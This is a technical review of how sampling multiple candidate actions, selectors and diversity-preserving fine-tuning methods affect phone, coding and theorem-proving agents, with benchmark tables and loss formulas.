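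The agents were often too confident for this to help much. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B had a mean entropy of 0.15 on AITZ and 0.08 on AndroidControl, two sets of recorded phone tasks. Its entropy was 0.26 on general questions about images and 0.34 on a test of calls to software interfaces. The output format of those calls was similar to that of the phone actions, so the format alone does not explain the low entropy on phone tasks.

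Actions chosen with high confidence were often wrong. When Xu and colleagues divided the AITZ steps into ten ranges by entropy, 35% of actions in the lowest range were wrong, compared with 58% in the highest. The true error rates may be lower, since recorded tasks usually count only one action per step as correct.

The next table shows how much a selector could gain from three candidates on recorded phone steps. The last column counts a step as correct if any of the three was right, so it is the upper limit for any selector.

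| Agent | One action | Agent's own choice of three | Choice using predicted images | Any of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 64.4% | 62.7% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Largest Qwen3-VL | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

A perfect selector would have raised the first three agents' scores by less than 3 points, and selecting with predicted images raised them by about 1 point or less. GPT-5.4 had more to gain from a perfect selector, and the actual selector achieved most of that gain. Gemini 3 Flash apparently improved from 46.4% to 71.6%, but the second figure may be an error. Its score with predicted images equals the upper limit on every part of the test, which would require a selector that never made a mistake.

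MAI-UI-8B is the only agent in the table that Xu and colleagues describe as an SFT agent. Its upper limit was 2.9 points above its single-action score, the same gap as for the general Qwen model of similar size, so the general model was already about as narrow on these tasks. But MAI-UI-8B was worse at choosing among its own candidates, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points when it chose from three. A fine-tuned policy may need a separate selector even when its candidates are no narrower than a general model's.

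Sampling more candidates did recover some of the missing actions. Xu and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 16 on AITZ, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. The share of steps with at least one correct candidate kept rising, and accuracy with predicted images rose almost in parallel, with no sign of levelling off. Accuracy with text descriptions did not keep up, because the descriptions became harder to tell apart as the set grew. In this case the selector limited the gain, since the same agent was still proposing useful new actions.

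Fan and colleagues found that Bel's gain for GUI-R1-3B increased as the number of samples rose to eight, and was about the same at 16. The right number of candidates therefore depends on both the agent and the selector. A developer can plot coverage and actual success against the number of candidates to see which one limits the search. If coverage keeps rising but success does not, the selector needs improvement. If both are flat, the search needs different candidates.

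### Live phone tasks and when to search

On AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks in real apps, the benefit of choosing among three candidates depended on the program running the agent. With a simple program called M3A and text predictions of what each action would change, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 40.1% to 44.6%, GPT-5.4 from 56.0% to 63.8% and Gemini 3 Flash from 50.6% to 66.6%. Xu and colleagues observed that stronger models proposed more varied usable actions, while weaker ones often repeated themselves.

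When added to a more elaborate program that already planned and checked its own work, the same search lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's success from 57.2% to 55.2%, and to 51.1% with predicted images. In one task, the agent correctly pressed the same button several times. The world model predicted that nothing would change, so the judge concluded that the agent was stuck in a loop and gave the correct action a strongly negative score. When the judge scores the correct action this low, adding candidates only gives it more wrong actions to choose from.

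Using the world model only at uncertain steps can reduce this problem. On AITZ, Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B reconsider its action after seeing the predicted result in words. Its accuracy was 57.1% when it did so at every step and 61.3% when it did so only at the roughly 13% of steps with high entropy. But this rule skips the steps where the agent is confident and wrong, where an alternative would most help a collapsed policy.

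### A tuned agent and its untuned parent

If fine-tuning makes candidates less diverse, search should help a tuned agent less than the model it came from. The results for Bel fit this prediction, with gains of 4.7 points for the fine-tuned GUI-R1-3B and 12.1 points for its parent, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Part of the difference arises because the parent model started out weaker, and a selector has more to correct when a model makes more mistakes. As a share of the wrong steps, Bel's net gain was 12% for GUI-R1-3B and 23% for its parent, which is a smaller gap but still a large one. This measure still doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the parent's mistakes may have been easier to recognise.

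The parent also produced more badly formed answers, but Fan and colleagues found that its gain was still the largest on steps where the greedy answer was well formed. The comparison also cannot measure the effect of SFT, because GUI-R1-3B was trained with reinforcement learning.

The coding results of Zainullina and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their fine-tuned Qwen model and GPT-4o started at nearly the same success rate, but lookahead added 9.6 points for Qwen and 7.2 for GPT-4o. This comparison is also confounded, because the critic was trained on attempts by the Qwen policies but none by GPT-4o. Still, it shows that a fine-tuned agent can benefit considerably from search when the critic suits it.

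If tuning makes an agent much more accurate, the developer should keep the tuned agent and find other ways to vary its candidates, even if the untuned model gains more from search. GUI-R1-3B got 60.7% of steps right without search, while its parent got only 58.8% with Bel.

### Proposals from several models

One way to vary the candidates is to draw them from different models, since a second model may be much more likely to propose an action that the first almost never proposes. Suppose the first model proposes the good action with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.2. Eight draws from the first model include the good action at least once 7.7% of the time, while four draws from each model include it 61% of the time.

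Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving*, compared search using one proposer model with search using four, with about the same number of model calls. They tested both versions on school mathematics, harder mathematics and commonsense questions. Both used Monte Carlo tree search, and each step in the tree was a smaller question with its answer. Llama-3.1-8B proposed all the steps in one version, while Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Ministral-8B and GLM-4-9B all proposed steps in the other.

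| Proposers | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH-500 | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 90.5% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Four models | 91.1% | 94.5% | 54.6% | 75.7% | 79.0% |

Four proposers did better on every test, but the average gain was only about 1.4 points. On MATH-500, the gain was eight more correct answers out of 500, which could be chance. On StrategyQA, the difference was almost zero.

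The gain is more likely to come from combining the models' different strengths than from replacing a weak proposer with better ones, because the three added models were not clearly stronger than Llama. Without search, they averaged 69.2% across the four tests, compared with 70.0% for Llama, and each scored lower than Llama on MATH-500.

However, part of the gain may come from voting. The search used majority votes to choose answers to the smaller questions and to estimate which paths were promising. Models that make different mistakes produce more reliable votes, even if they propose no better steps. An agent that uses a critic or judge instead of voting would not get this benefit.

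Yang and colleagues also tested versions in which the models read all the proposed answers and combined them into new ones. With four models both proposing and combining, the average was 80.0%. Variety was more useful in the proposals, since using a single model to propose answers lowered the average by 1.2 points, while using a single model to combine them lowered it by 0.5.

Accuracy generally increased as the number of models rose from one to four, although on MATH-500 it fell slightly with the fourth. A developer who tries this method should add one model at a time, because a poor proposer uses up draws and gives the selector more bad candidates.

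In *SYMPHONY*, Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) tested mixed proposers on questions, programming and a simulated web shop, which is closer to agent work. They report that adding different models produced more unique branches at each point in the search tree and more accurate results. Their system also lets the models share written lessons from failed attempts and gives less weight to uncertain value estimates, so comparing the complete system with other search methods does not measure the effect of mixed proposers alone.

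The program in *SYMPHONY* decides which model to call from its average score so far and the number of times it has already been called:

priority = average score + α √(ln(total calls) / (calls to this model + 1))

The second term gives higher priority to models that the program has called less often, and α sets the term's weight. Suppose α is 1 and the program has made 100 calls. A model with 79 calls and an average score of 0.6 has a priority of 0.84, while one with 21 calls and an average of 0.5 has a priority of 0.96, so the program calls the second model next. This keeps a less successful model in use, which helps if it sometimes finds actions that the better one misses.

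### Experiments that change diversity itself

Adding samples raises coverage even if the policy is as narrow as before, so an experiment on the effect of diversity must fix the number of candidates and the selector, and change only how the program obtains the candidates. Nebius's temperature test does this for a fine-tuned coding agent, with four candidates at every setting. The best setting was near T = 0.9, but temperature also changes the quality of each action, so the test measures the combined effect of diversity and quality.

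Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on two of their reasoning tasks, using a single model at five temperatures from 0.25 to 1.25. As the search paths became more varied, accuracy rose and then fell, and the best temperature differed between the two tasks. The search with four models, at its default settings, was more accurate than the single-model search at any of the five temperatures. This suggests that the source of the variety matters as much as the amount. However, their measure of variety counts different word sequences, so it can count mere rewording as variety.

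Xu and colleagues also tried using every element on the screen as a candidate, instead of the phone agent's own proposals. AITZ lists these elements, about 35 per screen on average. For each one, the world model predicted what would happen if the agent used it, and Qwen3-VL-8B chose an action after seeing all the predictions. The table compares this with selection among the agent's own samples.

| Source of the candidates | Correct steps |
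|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one action | 56.0% |
| Sampled actions, chosen by Qwen using predicted images | 58.2% |
| Nine sampled actions, any of them correct | 66.0% |
| All screen elements, chosen by Qwen using predicted images | 70.4% |

The last result is higher than the upper limit for any selector choosing among the nine samples. So on at least 4% of steps, the agent found the right action in the full list when the nine samples did not include it.

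This is the clearest evidence here that a phone agent's own proposals can limit a search. The comparison changes both the number of candidates and their source, though, and it gives the model much more information before it decides. It also used about 1.6 million tokens, 11 times as many as choosing among sampled actions with the same kind of prediction.

Listing every option works only when the environment provides a list. A game can list its legal moves and a phone can often list its buttons, but a terminal accepts an almost unlimited number of commands, so a coding agent needs a model to propose the alternatives. None of these experiments used the same selector to compare ordinary samples from a fine-tuned coding agent with an equal number of deliberately varied commands.

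## Fine-tuning so that the model keeps several good actions

A developer who controls the training can try to keep good alternatives in the policy instead of recovering them later with prompts or temperature. Choosing a different checkpoint takes the least compute because it needs no new training. The other methods change the data, the loss or the reinforcement learning that often follows SFT. Most experiments used mathematics problems, and only two methods have results from terminal or coding agents.

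### Choosing a checkpoint by coverage

A developer who plans to search should keep the checkpoint with the highest coverage at the number of samples the search will use, even if a later checkpoint has better single-sample accuracy. In the mathematics experiment of Chen, Raventós and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint from the second epoch instead of the fourth would have raised coverage with 16 samples by 8.5 percentage points and lowered single-sample accuracy by 2.1 points.

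*LLM4Cov* (2026) reports a weaker version of this conflict in an agent that writes test programs for hardware designs. Between the last two stages of SFT, the share of tasks solved in one attempt rose from 67.0% to 69.2%, while the share solved at least once in five attempts fell from 84.3% to 81.9%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 tasks, so the drop probably amounts to only two tasks.

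Coverage depends only on the total probability of good actions, so a policy with one good action can have the same coverage as a policy with five. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. The wording of correct solutions was 15% less varied after reinforcement learning, but neither model consistently solved more problems in 8 or 32 attempts. A developer should also count distinct good actions, because when two checkpoints have similar coverage, the more varied one gives the agent more options if its usual action fails.

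### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, avoid the choice between an early and a late checkpoint by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

w = ½ w(early) + ½ w(late)

Averaging the weights of an early and a later checkpoint gives a single model that runs as fast as either one. Gemma-2-2B and a smaller Qwen model were fine-tuned on mathematics problems for ten epochs, and the early weights came from the end of the first. Ordinary checkpoints kept improving with one sample, but their coverage with 4 or 32 samples peaked much earlier, while the averaged models kept improving on both measures. On 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint when a vote or a reward model was used to choose among several answers.

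To see why both measures can improve, take two samples per problem. Coverage is then

1 − (average error rate)² − (variance of accuracy across problems)

If the model is right half the time on every problem, coverage (the chance that at least one of two attempts is right) is 75%. If it is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the rest, average accuracy is still 50%, but coverage falls to 59%. Long fine-tuning lowers the error rate but makes accuracy vary more between problems, because the model settles on one answer to each. A higher temperature raises the error rate and reduces the variance. On school mathematics problems, averaging lowered both the error rate and the variance, and no ordinary checkpoint matched the final averaged model's coverage at any of four temperatures up to 1.6.

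Even so, repeated sampling often misses right answers that are among the model's most probable. At Gemma's best checkpoints, ordinary sampling found the right answer to 57% of the school problems in two draws and 67% in four. Dang and colleagues estimate that taking the model's two most probable distinct answers would have found it for 76%, and taking the top four for 83%.

Averaging was tested only on mathematics, mostly with very small models, and did not reduce single-sample accuracy. An agent developer can test an averaged model on the saved states like any other checkpoint, and should check that its actions still parse.

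### Several good actions for each state

In the board games, training on every optimal move preserved much of the variety. For a coding agent, the developer can use the sandbox test for dropped actions to find alternatives, then add a separate training example for each one that works about as well as the usual action. This requires many extra runs per state, so it makes the most sense at steps where the agent often fails.

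Each added action needs its own reasoning, because attaching it to the old reasoning would teach the model to contradict what it has just written. When *State-OPD* held the reasoning of a Qwen3-4B agent fixed in ALFWorld, 88.5% of the tests produced a single action, against 44.3% when the model also rewrote the reasoning.

When a developer has more successful attempts than the training budget allows, it matters which ones are used for training. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, label the steps of each correct solution with fixed rules and turn the labels' frequency, order and position into a vector. They group similar vectors and, within each group, repeatedly select the solution farthest from those already chosen. This method needs no model calls and runs on CPUs.

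The experiments compared varied selections of SFT data with deliberately similar ones of the same size from the same pool, and applied the same reinforcement learning afterwards. On puzzle types absent from the SFT data, varied selection raised OLMo3-7B's coverage with eight samples by 16.9 points. Across all the puzzles, the model trained on varied data solved 1,133 that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. When a single teacher had written every solution, the gain on ten mathematics tests was 3.4 to 6.2 points. Comparison with a deliberately narrow selection exaggerates the benefit, but varied selection also beat random selection on three public datasets.

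These gains appeared after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Before that stage, the model trained on varied data was slightly less accurate on average, but it had both successes and failures on 35 of 64 mathematics problems, compared with 30 for the other model. Zhang, Wu and Li did not test agents, but for a coding agent, the sequence of searches, edits and test runs could serve as the vector.

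### GEM's loss, step by step

Li and colleagues leave the data alone and change the loss. At each position, GEM takes the model's probabilities p and makes a sharper copy q by applying a temperature β below 1. Li and colleagues use 0.7. It then holds q fixed and minimises

L = Σ q(j) log p(j) − log p(y)

where y is the example's token. The gradient with respect to the score of token i is q(i) − t(i), where t is the one-hot target. Cross-entropy has p(i) − t(i), so the only change is that q replaces p.

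With the four probabilities from the earlier example, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, q is about 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06. If the example contains the third token, GEM lowers the leading token's score slightly more than cross-entropy does, and the least likely token's score slightly less. The difference is larger once the model has learned the example. If the example's token has a probability of 0.97 and three alternatives have 0.01 each, cross-entropy lowers each alternative's score by 0.01 times the learning rate and GEM lowers it by 0.0014 times the learning rate, so the alternatives disappear about seven times more slowly with GEM.

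Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, once with cross-entropy and once with GEM. On short programming exercises, the GEM model solved 82.5% at least once in 100 samples, compared with 75.5% for the cross-entropy model. Single-sample accuracy was almost the same (32.6% with GEM, 32.7% with cross-entropy). GEM also uses about as much memory as ordinary training and runs at about the same speed.

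Later tests on mathematics give conflicting results on whether GEM lowers accuracy. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that GEM raised average accuracy from 48.5% to 49.3%. Chen, Liu and Meng found that it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in one model and 1.7 in another, and that both models were still behind after reinforcement learning. None of these experiments involved an agent.

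### Protecting only tokens with real alternatives

Wang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy, adding a bonus for entropy at every token. Token entropy rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts did not. When they increased the bonus further, some token distributions became nearly uniform and training became unstable. Maximising entropy pushes the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so it makes unsuitable tokens more likely along with good alternatives.

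SED-SFT, the method of Chen, Liu and Meng, changes the loss only at positions where the model seems to have a choice. It adds up the probabilities of the two most likely tokens and selects the roughly 30% of positions where this sum is lowest. At those positions, it adds (p − ½)² to the cross-entropy loss, where p is the probability of the example's token. This multiplies the usual gradient by (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which is 0.28 at p = 0.9 and 0.03 at p = 0.99. The push towards the example's token weakens but never reverses, so SED-SFT, like GEM, only slows the loss of alternatives that the data omit.

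This selection rule could miss important choices that an agent makes. If the model gives `pytest` a probability of 0.6 and `sed` 0.4, the two add up to 1, so the rule treats the position as having no alternatives.

On eight mathematics tests, SED-SFT lowered accuracy after SFT by 1.0 point for a Qwen model and 0.2 for a Llama model. After reinforcement learning, the two models scored 1.2 and 2.1 points higher than their counterparts fine-tuned with cross-entropy. Selecting about 20% of positions instead of 30% nearly eliminated the Llama gain, so the published figure may be partly due to lucky tuning. Chen, Liu and Meng did not measure coverage.

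Wang and colleagues propose CurioSFT, which trains the model partly on the outputs of a slightly older copy of itself. CurioSFT raises the copy's temperature to between 1.1 and 1.5, which increases entropy most at tokens where the copy is already uncertain. It also penalizes differences between the model's log-probabilities and the copy's. Raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so plausible alternatives remain more likely than implausible ones, but it doesn't restore alternatives that the model has already lost.

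CurioSFT raised average single-sample accuracy on six mathematics tests from 48.5% to 51.0% after SFT, and from 53.7% to 58.7% after reinforcement learning. For a Llama model, the gain after SFT was only 0.5 points. Each training step took 53.9 seconds instead of 43.2. Like SED-SFT, the method has results only on written answers.

### Limiting confidence at each step

Chen, Raventós and colleagues train directly for coverage. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the coverage of N samples, where p is the probability that the model gives the example's answer:

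L = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1, this loss is cross-entropy. With N = 8, its gradient is 83% as strong as cross-entropy's when the probability p of the answer is 0.05, 40% as strong at p = 0.2 and 3% at p = 0.5. Training therefore has little further effect on p once eight samples are likely to include the answer.

For worked solutions to mathematics problems, N was 64 and p was estimated by sampling. After five epochs, coverage with 64 samples was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy, but single-sample accuracy fell from 9.9% to 7.8%.

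Their theorem-proving experiment is closer to an agent's work. At each step, the model writes a tactic, which is a command to a proof assistant. The proof assistant checks the tactic and returns the new state of the proof. They applied the loss to each tactic separately, so N sets roughly how many tactics the model keeps as options at each step. The table shows the share of theorems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model proved in about 4,000 attempts per theorem, unless stated otherwise.

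| Training | Mathlib | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (N = 1) | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| N = 4 | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| N = 8 | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| N = 16 | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| N = 32 | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| All five models together, about 20,000 attempts | 62.2% | 43.6% |
| Cross-entropy, about 20,000 attempts | 57.0% | 39.5% |

No single setting gained more than about two points. Combining the five models gained 5.2 and 4.1 points over cross-entropy with the same number of attempts. Some of that gain may come from using five separately trained models, since the baseline was one model sampled five times as often.

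Low confidence also makes long tasks less likely to succeed. If the right tactic has a probability of one in eight at every step, a four-step proof succeeds on average once in 4,096 attempts. Half the training proofs had two steps or fewer, while a coding agent may need 50 steps. A developer who limits confidence at every step therefore also needs a selector at every step.

### Training on the terminal's output

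Agent training normally applies the loss only to the text the agent wrote. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) also applies the loss to the observations, so the model learns to predict what each command will print. This needs no extra data or computation, because the observations are already in the training text.

Two Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on 50,000 terminal attempts, then both were trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table shows the share of 89 terminal tasks solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

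| Model and loss | After SFT, 1 attempt | After SFT, 16 attempts | After GRPO, 1 attempt | After GRPO, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 4.5% | 16.9% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| 4B, with observations | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2% | 24.7% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| 8B, with observations | 7.9% | 22.5% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

After GRPO, the 8B model trained on observations solved 24 tasks at least once, three more than the other model, but scored 1.3 points lower on single attempts. Before GRPO it was worse on both measures, so training on observations offers little to a developer who stops at SFT. Raising the other model's temperature until the two models had the same entropy did not close the gap in tasks solved at least once. The extra entropy was mostly in arguments, flags and file paths, so some of it may come from variants of the same command rather than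 different approaches.

### Why reinforcement learning can narrow the policy further

Suppose two actions are equally good, and the policy gives one a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.03. In eight attempts, the first appears at least once 94% of the time and the second 22% of the time, so reinforcement learning usually rewards the first and lowers the probability of the second.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this selection effect favours answers that were already likely. Even if training finds every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had, so the first action here gains ten times as much as the second.

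Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with several equally good actions, reinforcement learning keeps only one of them unless a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. With the penalty, the good actions keep their starting proportions, so the training cannot restore a balance that SFT has destroyed. The 8B terminal agent trained only on actions fits this account. GRPO raised its single-attempt success by 3.1 points but lowered its coverage with 16 attempts by 1.1 points, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

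### Rewarding unlikely successes

Differential smoothing, the method of Gai and colleagues, changes the advantage A, the number that tells GRPO how strongly to reinforce a response y:

A − γ₁ log π(y) if the response is correct

A + γ₂ log π(y) if it is wrong

The logarithm is negative, so an unlikely correct response gets a larger bonus than a likely one, and an unlikely mistake gets a larger penalty. The larger bonus preserves variety among correct responses, and the larger penalty discourages the model from spreading probability over new mistakes.

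On five mathematics tests, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, differential smoothing improved single-sample accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points and coverage with 64 samples by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In one comparison at 8,192 attempts, ordinary GRPO scored 3.8 points below the original model, while differential smoothing scored 1.6 points above it. Gai and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and number puzzles, but not on agents.

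They also tested a uniform entropy bonus during reinforcement learning. With eight samples, it raised coverage by 3.4% on a puzzle with about 16 correct solutions per problem, but lowered it by 9.0% on a puzzle with 1.5 solutions per problem. Many steps of an agent's task have only one right command, so a uniform bonus is a poor choice for agent tasks too.

### EntroPO on coding agents

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, tested their method, EntroPO, on complete coding tasks. They first fine-tune a model on successful attempts. The model and its teacher then attempt new problems, and automated tests label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second round of training favours the successes but adds a reward for entropy. In the simplest case, the best policy is

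π(y) ∝ π(ref)(y)^(β/α) · exp(u(y)/α)

Here π(ref) is the model after SFT, u measures success, β is the penalty for moving away from π(ref), and α is β plus the weight of the entropy reward. The exponent β/α is below 1, so it flattens π(ref) just as a temperature of α/β would, while u shifts probability towards successful attempts.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved with the better of two versions of the method for most models.

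| Model | SFT, one attempt | EntroPO, one attempt | EntroPO, selected from 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8% | 51.6% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.5% | 53.5% | 58.7% |

Single-attempt success rose in every model, so the variety did not visibly reduce it. Much of the gain over SFT probably comes from learning from failures, which are not in SFT's training data. The fairer baseline is the same training without the entropy reward. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, EntroPO beat that baseline too, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Raising the baseline's temperature did not help, and its success rate fell at temperatures above 0.9.

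EntroPO needs a second training stage and a large set of problems with automated tests. Its 16 candidates were whole attempts, so a developer who wants several commands at each step should count the distinct actions on the saved states before relying on it. The selector also needs checking. After discarding attempts that failed its checks, it chose the longest remaining attempt on SWE-bench Verified but the shortest on SWE-bench Lite. Yu, Cheng and colleagues based this rule partly on what they had observed on those benchmarks.
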